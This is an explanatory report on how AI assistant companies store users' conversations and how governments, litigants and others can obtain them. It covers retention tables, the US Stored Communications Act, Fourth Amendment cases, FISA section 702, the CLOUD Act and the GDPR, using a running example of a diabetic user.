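# Who can obtain personal conversations with AI assistants: governments, companies and technical protections

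## What an assistant company stores and who can ask for it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and DeepSeek are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Most run on the company's servers, not on the user's device, so every question goes to the company. It normally arrives in a form the company can read, as law professors Christakis and Swire (2026) explain in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, and the company normally keeps a copy.

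People share intimate things in these stored conversations. In a 2024 Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 US consumers, 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) cites both that figure and a British study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. No duty of secrecy like a doctor's or a lawyer's covers what people type.

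### One question, many records

Suppose a user has just learned that she has type 2 diabetes and has missed a health insurance payment. She sends an assistant on her phone a photo of the insurer's warning letter and asks whether she is still covered and what treatment will cost.

An assistant company holds account records on a user before she types a word. These are data about her other than her conversations with the assistant, including her name, email, payment details, login times, and the IP address that identifies her internet connection. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) also lists device identifiers, crash logs and her general location. Before storing that location with her chats, Google broadens it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users.

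The conversation content consists of her question, the photographed letter and the assistant's reply. The letter shows her address and policy number, which is probably more than she meant to share. ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately from the conversation, and according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting the chat does not delete the saved file. If she speaks to Meta AI instead of typing, the voice recording is available in her history only temporarily, but the transcript stays there.

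Suppose she has also linked her email account so that the assistant can find the insurer's earlier messages. OpenAI stores the data that ChatGPT took from a connected app for as long as the conversation exists, even if she disconnects the app. Gemini also sends data to connected services, which keep it under their own rules.

The software also makes its own records about her. Many assistants have a memory feature, which stores facts from one chat for use in later ones. Google tells users that Gemini may draw on sensitive information from their chats to personalise its answers, and it lets them read and edit the summary made from those chats. An entry might read "has diabetes, worried about premiums".

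Companies also run classifiers, programs that sort text by type, over chats to find breaches of their rules. If she is short of money and asks how to buy her medicine without a prescription, a classifier might flag the chat, rightly or wrongly. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company, which makes Claude, keeps the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven.

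If a user clicks the thumbs-up button, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. If she allows Anthropic to train models on her chats, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. De-identified data lacks direct identifiers such as a name or account number, though someone may still be able to trace it to a person. Google's human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even after she deletes the originals. Disconnecting a chat from her account does not by itself remove her name from a photographed letter in that chat.

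OpenAI says its backups may keep a saved file from a business workspace for up to 30 days after the file is deleted or expires.

Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Meta's general privacy policy now also covers what other people tell its AI about a user. If a user's sister asks Meta AI how to support a diabetic relative and names the user, Meta holds that information too.

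Content and account records have different legal protections. US police, for example, generally need a warrant to read content but can get many account records with less. Memory entries and safety scores don't fit neatly into either category. A memory entry is neither her message nor the reply, but anyone who obtained it would learn the diagnosis, so for practical purposes it belongs with content. An outsider would learn much less from a safety score, mainly that software once flagged something as suspicious.

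### Consumer, business and programming-interface accounts

Companies keep different records of a conversation depending on the type of account. Consumer accounts, free or paid, are those individuals open for themselves. Christakis reports that all five services he compared (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) train on consumer chats by default, a practice largely limited to consumer products. OpenAI, for example, does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

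A business account protects the employer's data but may not keep an employee's conversations private from the employer. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can download data exports that include even temporary incognito chats. Enterprise customers can also extend the usual 30-day retention period. An employer could therefore learn that an employee asked about diabetes from her work account.

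API (application programming interface) accounts let a developer's own software send prompts to the model. People may use a health or budgeting app that does this without knowing it. The app's developer and the model company can then each hold a copy of a user's question, under separate policies. DeepSeek (2026) explicitly excludes such apps from its privacy policy and leaves the developer to tell users what happens to their data.

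API terms are usually stricter about retention. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, and some customers have negotiated "zero data retention". But since 9 June 2026, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has held prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most customers with zero-retention agreements. The company says it does this because some attacks only become visible across many requests. It also says that by default no employee can read the stored chats, and that a tamper-proof log records every access by its approved reviewers. The reasoning seems sound, but the change suggests that zero retention is a contract term that a company can revise when it releases a new product.

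### How long the copies last

Retention means how long a company keeps data, including after the user deletes it. The table covers consumer accounts in 2026. Meta's help page on deleting Meta AI chats gives no period, so the figures for Meta come from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and quotes Meta's general privacy policy and terms of service. Meta's entry for temporary chats comes from its May 2026 announcement of Incognito Chat, *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*.

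| Assistant | Ordinary chat | After the user deletes it | Temporary chat | Chat flagged for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, OpenAI | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days; longer for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 days | No fixed period |
| Claude, Anthropic | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Gemini, Google | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or no limit by choice | No period in the notice; human-reviewed chats up to 3 years | 72 hours | No fixed period; human-reviewed chats up to 3 years |
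| Meta AI, ConductAtlas and Meta | No fixed period; Meta decides case by case | Up to 90 days under Meta's general terms | Not saved | No period on the help page |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek | As long as the account exists | No period in the policy | No such mode in the policy | As long as DeepSeek needs to deal with the violation |

Data from deleted chats can remain after the 30-day deletion periods. OpenAI exempts chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Anthropic will not use a deleted chat in future training, but does not remove it from training runs already under way or models already trained. A court can also order a company to preserve chats it would otherwise delete, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

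Temporary chat modes have similar names, but companies keep the chats for different lengths of time. On ChatGPT and Claude, a "temporary" or "incognito" chat stays out of the visible history and out of memory, while the company keeps a readable copy for about a month. Google keeps its copy for 72 hours. However, if a user with activity-saving switched off sends feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of her chats and may keep them for three years.

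### Which country's law applies

Three facts connect a conversation to a country's law: where the company is based, where it stores the data, and where the user is. If the woman with diabetes lives in Ohio, uses an American assistant, and her chats are stored on a server in Virginia, all three point to the United States. Often they point to different countries. If she lives in Lyon and uses Gemini, her provider is Google Ireland Limited, because Google assigns users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland to its Irish company and everyone else to Google LLC in the US. If she lives in London, her Gemini provider is Google LLC, but Anthropic makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for British users' data.

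Where a company stores conversations matters because a government can send officers to a building on its own territory. But a company's home country can also obtain data that the company stores abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider within US jurisdiction must produce data it controls in response to a valid order, even if the server is in Dublin.

The law where the user lives can also bind a foreign company. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, collects, processes and stores personal data in China, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies when it offers its chatbot to people in the EU. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, argues that several European regulators misdescribed the situation as a "transfer" of data to China. Under the GDPR, a transfer happens when someone already subject to the regulation sends data to a separate recipient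 outside the EU. DeepSeek has no European office that does this, and the Lyon user's question goes straight from her phone to the Chinese company. Under guidance from the EU's data protection board, the GDPR's chapter on transfers therefore does not apply, but the rest of the regulation does. DeepSeek still needs a legal basis for using her data, must tell her what it does with it, must keep it secure, and must appoint a representative in the EU.

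DeepSeek first claimed that EU law did not apply to it, and every data protection authority that considered the claim rejected it. Italy banned the service within 72 hours, and the ban was still in force a year later. The Berlin regulator asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores, but both declined. DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in late May 2025, about four months after the Italian ban, and continued to store Europeans' data in China. So the user's location may give her legal rights, but the company's location does more to determine who can enforce them and which police can demand data from it.

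Who can obtain a conversation depends on the service, not the model behind it. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, and an organisation that runs one on its own machines sends no prompts to China.

### The routes out

Conversations with an AI assistant can be disclosed or used in five main ways. A government can serve a legal order on the company (compelled disclosure). The company can report a chat to the authorities without being asked (police referral). An opponent in a lawsuit can demand the records as evidence. The company can use the chats for training, for human review or, on some services, for choosing advertisements. Outsiders, such as the makers of browser extensions, can copy a conversation and sell it without the assistant company's involvement.

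*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You? Part 2* (Christakis, June 2026) follows chats through police referral, government demands, lawsuits and data breaches. Its central finding is that these exposures share a source, because the retention, memory, logging, personalisation and connected tools that make a chatbot useful also make its records easy to preserve, search, disclose and exploit. In the case of the diabetes chat, someone who wants to know about the diagnosis need not find the original conversation, because a later summary saved in memory contains it. Because the email account is connected, a single demand can also yield the insurer's letters.

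This legal analysis, based mainly on US law, is better evidence of what can happen to a stored chat than of how often it does. Christakis himself notes that the criteria, volumes and error rates of police referrals are almost entirely outside public view. Still, the central claim is hard to dispute, and a breach illustrates it. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz Research found a DeepSeek database, with more than a million lines that included chat histories, open to the public internet, where no court order was needed to reach it.

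Meta's Incognito Chat is a contrasting case that supports the finding. It runs inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a server designed to keep even its operator from reading the data inside. This design makes the assistant less useful, because it loses the conversation when the user leaves and carries nothing over to the next one. A woman who wanted help through months of treatment would have to explain her diagnosis again each time.

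## How US police obtain conversations

American police compel disclosure of conversations mainly under the Stored Communications Act (SCA), the 1986 law that limits when service providers may or must disclose stored communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), senators worried at the time that messages held on another party's computer might have no constitutional protection. The SCA therefore protects these messages by statute and requires police to provide stronger justification for obtaining more revealing data.

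### What each kind of order yields

Suppose police in Ohio are investigating a man who sells medicines without prescriptions. They find messages between him and the woman with diabetes, and learn that she has a ChatGPT account.

The easiest step for police is a preservation request under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, which needs no judge's approval. The company must keep a copy of the user's data, including prompts, for 90 days, and police can renew the request for another 90. The company discloses nothing at this stage, but if the user deletes a chat the next day, the copy remains. OpenAI would normally erase a deleted chat within about 30 days. Anthropic received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

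Police can use a subpoena to get a user's basic account records, such as their name and IP addresses. A prosecutor or grand jury can issue one without a judge first weighing the evidence.

Police need a court order under section 2703(d) to get other records that are not content. A judge must find "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. This standard is lower than probable cause. For an AI assistant, these records might include device identifiers or a log of which features a person used and when.

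Police need a warrant for the content itself: her question about buying medicine, the photographed letter and the assistant's reply. A judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what police are looking for with particularity. (In an emergency that threatens life, the SCA separately allows a company to disclose data without any order.)

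Company policies mostly follow the same steps. Under a policy that took effect on 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) discloses content to US police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. The request must also identify the account unambiguously and state a time period. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. If a gag order prevents this, it tells the user when the order expires. xAI, which makes Grok, accepts a "subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves unclear whether it requires a warrant for content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks Anthropic could also be more precise on this point.

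### Whether a chat with a machine counts as "contents"

Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, argue that the SCA protects conversations with AI assistants, even though Congress wrote it for messages between people. They draw on the law's legislative history to argue that a prompt can be the contents of an electronic communication even if no second person receives it. Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Salgado ran Google's law enforcement and information security work for 13 years.

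Riana Pfefferkorn, who writes on surveillance law at Stanford, adds that visiting a website also means exchanging data with a computer, and courts have readily treated those exchanges as electronic communications for more than 20 years. Her paper, *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that courts have also treated search queries and text typed into web forms as contents. In her view, the assistant's replies are contents too, because the SCA's definition covers information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Under that definition, a memory entry such as "has diabetes, worried about premiums" should also be contents, since it restates what the user told the assistant.

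No court has settled whether chatbot companies count as providers under the Stored Communications Act (SCA). In April 2026, a panel of privacy lawyers published in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many of them probably do, but conceded that the law's outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree. One provision covers contents that a provider holds "solely" for storage or computer processing, so a prosecutor could argue that it doesn't cover consumer chats that a company also uses to train its models.

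Older exceptions in the SCA also weaken its protection. On some readings, Pell and Salgado explain, police need no warrant for content that the user has already opened or that is more than 180 days old. Applied literally to an assistant, the exception for opened content would cover almost everything, because a user normally reads each reply as it appears. Pell and Salgado want Congress to replace these exceptions with a single warrant rule. For now, the main obstacle to using them is *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a provider. According to Best Lawyers, the court also held the SCA unconstitutional to the extent that it allows warrantless access to content. Large technology companies have since required a warrant as standard practice.

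The SCA also does not let a defendant exclude evidence from court just because police broke its rules to get it. If police obtained the Ohio woman's chats with only a subpoena, she would have to show that they had violated the Constitution to have the chats excluded.

### From bank records to *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant when they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that protection for information they give to a third party. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in cases about a customer's bank records (1976) and the numbers a telephone subscriber dialled (1979), reasoning in both that the customer had voluntarily given the information to a company. Read broadly, the doctrine would cover every prompt a user sends to an AI company.

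*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed the third-party doctrine. Police had used a court order under the Stored Communications Act, not a warrant, to get records of the cell towers that a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days or more of these records was a search. It declined to apply the doctrine because the records were far more revealing than bank slips, and because people do not really "share" them, since a phone generates them automatically and modern life is hardly possible without one.

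The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a crime scene. Google searched its Location History records and produced anonymous data on 19 users within 150 metres of the credit union. Police narrowed the list to nine, then to three, and Google supplied those three users' names, including Okello Chatrie's.

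The Court held, by six votes to three, that police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. It did not matter that police had obtained only two hours of data, or that Chatrie had switched the feature on himself. Kagan wrote that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires a choice like that, and that they do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

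The Court did not decide whether the search was lawful. It sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether each step of the warrant had probable cause and was specific enough. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled that the second and third steps failed, because officers could choose whom to investigate further without returning to a judge. The appeals court must also reconsider the good-faith exception, under which courts admit evidence that police gathered while reasonably relying on a defective warrant. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this exception will almost certainly defeat Chatrie's own claim.

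*Chatrie* concerns location data, so it does not by itself protect chat logs. But Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even on Google's servers. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* describes this comparison as groundwork for protecting a broad range of personal data in the cloud. A chat history fits the comparison well because users reread it, add to it and delete parts of it, much as they would a journal. Gorsuch's separate theory might also protect chats, since he treated Location History as Chatrie's property partly because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it.

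Justice Alito wrote in dissent that the majority had left no usable boundary. He asked why location data should differ from bank records, which can reveal visits to a psychiatrist or gifts to a church, yet which the Constitution still lets police obtain without a warrant. He said the third-party doctrine still applies to Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, but that the majority's reasoning might soon protect them. He also stressed that Google, like a bank, used its customers' data for its own business.

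That objection is relevant to assistants because a prompt resembles a Google search as much as an email, and companies that train on chats use them for their own purposes. The Perkins Coie panel noted that when a user relies on plug-ins or chains of AI agents, more companies handle the data, and a court might find her expectation of privacy less reasonable. Most courts will probably still require a warrant for ordinary chats, since the majority rejected the argument based on voluntary use.

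 Pfefferkorn is more cautious. After *Carpenter*, she points out, many lower courts read the decision narrowly when they considered other kinds of surveillance.

### Known accounts and searches of every user

In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security obtained the first publicly known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. Gizmodo reported that *Forbes* found it that October among records that a court in Maine had unsealed. An undercover agent had been talking online to the administrator of several child abuse sites, whom investigators knew only by a username. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared two of his prompts and the replies. Neither exchange had anything to do with the crime. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

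The agent quoted the exchanges in a warrant application. The warrant identified the user by those exchanges and an approximate date of 18 April 2025, and ordered OpenAI to disclose his name, account credentials, session histories and IP addresses for that month. According to *Forbes*, the government also sought his other conversations and payment data. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet whose contents are not public, and the government has since arrested a suspect.

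The FBI, by contrast, already knew who its suspect was when it sought a warrant to xAI, so it could specify his account, and it obtained his prompts to Grok. That warrant remains sealed, so its legal basis is unknown. The Homeland Security agent cited the SCA's provisions on contents. Pfefferkorn takes the two warrants as a sign that federal practice is to get a warrant for chats, though she allows that the Homeland Security agent may simply have copied the wording from a template for email.

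A reverse prompt warrant orders a company to identify whoever entered a given prompt, instead of naming a known account. The Maine warrant used this method, but it was aimed at one person, and the long, unusual exchanges made a false match very unlikely. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers it properly limited for that reason. She is concerned about the next such warrant, because if OpenAI can find the account behind one exchange, it can presumably list every account behind a common one.

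Police have already sent this broader kind of warrant to search engines. In an arson case, they might ask for everyone who searched for the burned building's address in the preceding fifteen days, which could include party guests and a pizza courier as well as the arsonist. A similar order to an assistant company might seek every user who asked how to buy insulin without a prescription. That list would include the woman in Ohio, who asked because she was short of money.

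Courts have not settled whether such an order is constitutional. In 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended warrant that the Fourth Amendment prohibits. Other courts have disagreed, and *Chatrie* did not resolve the question. The Perkins Coie panel thought courts might accept a precisely drafted request for particular chats more readily than a list of common search terms.

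Google's experience with geofence warrants suggests how fast police demand can grow. It received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. What police obtain also depends on whether the company resists. In the *Chatrie* investigation, police first sought further data on all 19 users and, according to Jackson, narrowed the request only because Google insisted. OpenAI requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, which gives it a reason to refuse a broad reverse prompt warrant, but no public case shows whether it would.

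### How many requests companies receive

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests. "Non-content" means account records. The figures for early 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which lists only the number of requests.

| Company and period | Type | Requests | Requests that led to disclosure | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | Non-content | 57 | 43 | 114 |
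| | Content | 13 | 10 | 17 |
| | Emergency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| | Content | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Non-content | 620 | Not listed | Not listed |
| | Content | 146 | Not listed | Not listed |
| | Emergency | 28 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 20 | 7 | 55 |
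| | Content | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| | Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The account figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI counts accounts whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic appears to count every account that a request covered. Anthropic had published nothing newer when it last updated its transparency page in July 2026.

Requests to OpenAI rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 309 a year later and 794 in the first half of 2026. Content requests rose about elevenfold over the same period. OpenAI had some 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the chance that police will ask it for any particular person's chats is still very small. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests, 65% of non-content requests and one of ten emergency requests.

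The tables omit national security demands, which OpenAI reports separately and only as a range (0–249 for the second half of 2025). OpenAI's counts also exclude cases in which the company contacts police on its own initiative, data that agencies buy, and demands in civil lawsuits. In some such lawsuits, a California judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooter's ChatGPT conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

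Companies' reports on government requests also don't show how many users' chats a company searched to answer a reverse warrant. If a company searched every account and found one match, the search would be counted as one request and one account. The EFF wants companies to report how many bulk orders they receive. Anthropic encourages agencies to approach its customers directly where possible, so if police get an employee's chats from her employer, the request isn't counted in Anthropic's figures.

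### Phones opened by consent

Police can often read conversations on the user's phone without going to the company. Since *Riley v. California* (2014), they have generally needed a warrant to search a phone, even after an arrest, unless the owner consents. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the *Washington Post* that "most people consent" and that chats often reach criminal cases this way.

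*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), the *Post*'s review of court records and local news, describes a case from Springfield, Missouri, where someone damaged 17 cars in a campus car park overnight in August 2025. The following month, police woke a Missouri State University student, who let them search his phone. At about 3:47 on the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT how much trouble he would be in for smashing several cars, and later, "Is there any way they could know it was me". Police arrested him several days after the search, based on those messages. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years' probation.

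Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs cited in only 12 court cases over two years. More investigations than that probably used them, since police don't have to present in court everything they collect, and a search that produces no charges may leave no public record.

A phone search and a warrant to the company can produce different evidence. An officer with an unlocked phone can usually see the user's whole saved history, including chats typed on another device. The officer would not normally see temporary or deleted chats, though the company may keep both for about a month. The officer may also see chats in other apps, email and photographs, which a warrant to the assistant company would not reach.

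## US intelligence orders and data about people abroad

US intelligence agencies can obtain the conversations of foreigners abroad without the kind of warrant that police need. Their main tool is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), added in 2008. They use it to make US companies hand over communications without a judge approving each target. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under a court approval that lasts until March 2027.

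### Who can be a target

According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), a target must be a non-US person, which excludes US citizens and permanent residents. Analysts must reasonably believe that the person is outside the United States and is likely to have, send or receive foreign intelligence. The intelligence must concern foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation or, since April 2025, the international trade in illegal drugs. A target need not have done anything wrong, so a foreign diplomat can qualify. A chemist in Lyon who asks an AI assistant about shipping fentanyl ingredients might also qualify, but a woman there who asks what insulin costs would not.

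Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) to approve these categories and the rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The court can refuse, as it did with the first version of the drug category. Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI choose individual targets without the court's approval, and Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's choices afterwards. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. Under the parts of FISA that require a judge to find probable cause for each target, they had about 606.

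The government then sends companies directives, which require immediate help. Agencies supply "selectors", such as a target's email address or phone number, and the company provides the matching communications. For an AI assistant, the selector would presumably be the address or number the user signed up with. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a company can challenge a directive before the FISC, and the court can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply.

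### Searches for Americans

Agencies may not target Americans under section 702, but they collect messages that Americans exchange with targets. Conversations with an assistant would probably yield fewer such messages than email, because the other party is a machine. But if the woman in Lyon pasted in an email from her sister in Ohio, the record of the conversation would include her sister's words.

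Analysts can search the collected data for an American's name or email address without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. In 2024 Congress wrote stricter approval rules into law and largely barred the FBI from running searches solely to find evidence of a crime.

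Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, judge in their *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) that these reforms are working. They worry, though, that agents now skip useful searches for fear of making a mistake. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

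Critics want a warrant for these searches because police would need one to get the same messages from the American's own account. The government answers that a search collects nothing new and can identify victims, such as the targets of a cyberattack. Three federal appeals courts have held that the original collection needs no warrant. In one of those cases, a trial judge in Brooklyn later held that the FBI's searches did need one, but declined to exclude the evidence.

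### Whether an assistant company must comply

Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a directive. FISA has long defined that term to include the two kinds of provider the Stored Communications Act covers, roughly messaging services and companies that store or process data for the public. No court has decided whether assistant companies are such providers, but Pfefferkorn says they are, and *From Prompt to Production*, an article in Colorado's bar journal, says they may well be. If they are, the government could already have sent them directives under the old definition.

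Congress widened the definition in 2024 because of a dispute over a different kind of business. A company that had received a directive denied that the definition covered it, and the FISC (2023) considered the dispute in a heavily redacted opinion. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the court ruled that the government could not compel this type of provider, reportedly a data centre for cloud computing. The new wording adds any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It exempts homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities.

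Attorney General Garland (2024) called this a narrowly tailored "technical amendment". Marc Zwillinger, an outside lawyer who had advised the court in the case, said the drafters used overly broad language because they would not name the provider they wanted to reach. The law firm ZwillGen warned that an earlier draft could cover landlords and shared workspaces. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP provision narrowed but remains classified* reproduces a proposal to confine the new wording to the type of service in the court case, but Congress did not enact it. The government told PCLOB's staff that it has applied the wording only in a limited way, but outsiders cannot easily check this. The change may affect users of AI assistants mainly through the data centres that host the service.

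### After the April 2026 expiry date

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress first extended it by ten days (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026) and then until 12 June. The House voted down a further extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008, as the privacy group EPIC had predicted in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

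Collection continues because existing directives stay in force until they expire, even after Congress's authority for new ones has ended. The FISC gave its latest one-year approval in March 2026, and agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating and go to court, but *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that people on all sides expected such challenges to fail. In 2008 the FISC enforced a directive after an earlier surveillance law had expired.

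The court's approval came with criticism that remains secret. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Wyden's office, includes a letter asking the government to publish the opinion within 15 days, but the government had not done so by late June. According to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026), the court found major compliance problems that affected Americans' constitutional rights, and the press reported that the administration was appealing.

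Supporters of section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress takes office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. The matter was still unresolved on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

If Congress does not renew the law, agencies will generally need an individual court order after March 2027. To read the Lyon chemist's chats, they would have to show probable cause that he was a foreign power or its agent. If Congress renews the law and requires warrants for searches, the change would help the sister in Ohio but not the chemist, because the proposed rule covers only Americans.

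### National security letters and what companies disclose

The FBI can also send a company a national security letter, which demands records without a judge's approval. The records must be relevant to a counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation. The FBI could use a letter to get account records from an AI assistant company, such as a user's name and length of service, but not prompts or replies. The FBI sent roughly 8,900 to 11,200 letters a year to companies of all kinds between 2023 and 2025.

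National security letters usually come with a gag order. To impose one, a senior FBI official must certify that disclosure could endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. The company may then tell its lawyers and the staff who need to know, but not the user. Since 2015 a company has been able to make the government justify the gag to a judge. The FBI must also reconsider it when the investigation closes, or three years after a full investigation opens.

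US law lets companies publish only ranges for the number of national security demands they receive. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives a range of 0–249 for national security letters and FISA demands combined. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* gives 0–99 demands for all of 2024, affecting 0–99 accounts. Companies may use this narrower range if they wait a year before publishing. Both ranges include zero, so the public cannot tell whether either company has received a section 702 directive.

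### The CLOUD Act in both directions

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether a US warrant could reach emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Under the Act, a warrant can reach data stored abroad if the provider controls it. The Act did not change the standard of proof.

The CLOUD Act also helps foreign police. US law normally forbids American providers to give content directly to a foreign government, which must instead ask the US authorities through a mutual legal assistance treaty, often a slow process. The Act allows the US to make agreements that lift this ban. Britain's took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. A British detective investigating a serious crime can obtain an order in Britain and have it served directly on an American provider. The US Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that Britain had made more than 20,000 requests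 in about two years, almost all for live interception.

Under these agreements, British and Australian authorities may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, but they can target people in other countries. If British authorities wanted the Lyon chemist's chats, they would normally have to notify France.

### A French user and an Irish server

Suppose the woman in Lyon uses an assistant from an American company whose Irish subsidiary stores her chats in Dublin. Police in Ohio are investigating a man who sold her medicine without a prescription. They obtain a warrant for her chats and serve it on the American parent company.

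If a parent company's staff can retrieve the chats of a foreign user abroad, a US judge will probably find that the company controls them. The server's location would not protect the user, and the Fourth Amendment probably would not either, since the Supreme Court has interpreted it narrowly for foreigners abroad. But the Stored Communications Act's warrant rule protects the user as it would an American.

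By contrast, Article 48 of the GDPR makes a foreign court's order to disclose personal data enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The Ohio prosecutors could use such a treaty to ask Ireland for the chats, which the Irish authorities could then obtain under Irish law. A warrant served on the parent company avoids this step. The company then risks contempt of court in Ohio if it refuses, or a fine in Europe of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it complies.

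However, Article 48 still allows transfers on other legal grounds. The EU's data protection board considers that the company needs both a legal basis for disclosing the data and a recognised ground for sending it abroad. Without an agreement, such grounds are hard to find in an ordinary criminal case. The CLOUD Act's special procedure for challenging orders that conflict with foreign law only covers countries that have an agreement with the US, and no EU-wide agreement was in force at the end of 2025. The company could still ask the judge to weigh French and Irish interests. American judges have often ordered companies to produce evidence despite such objections, so the police would probably get the chats before any European regulator acted.

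### The dispute over transfers to the United States

Article 48 concerns individual orders, but European courts have also heard challenges to companies' routine transfers of personal data to the US, partly because of section 702. In *Schrems II* in 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, which then covered many of these transfers. The case grew out of a complaint against Facebook by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The judges held that US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no independent court to complain to.

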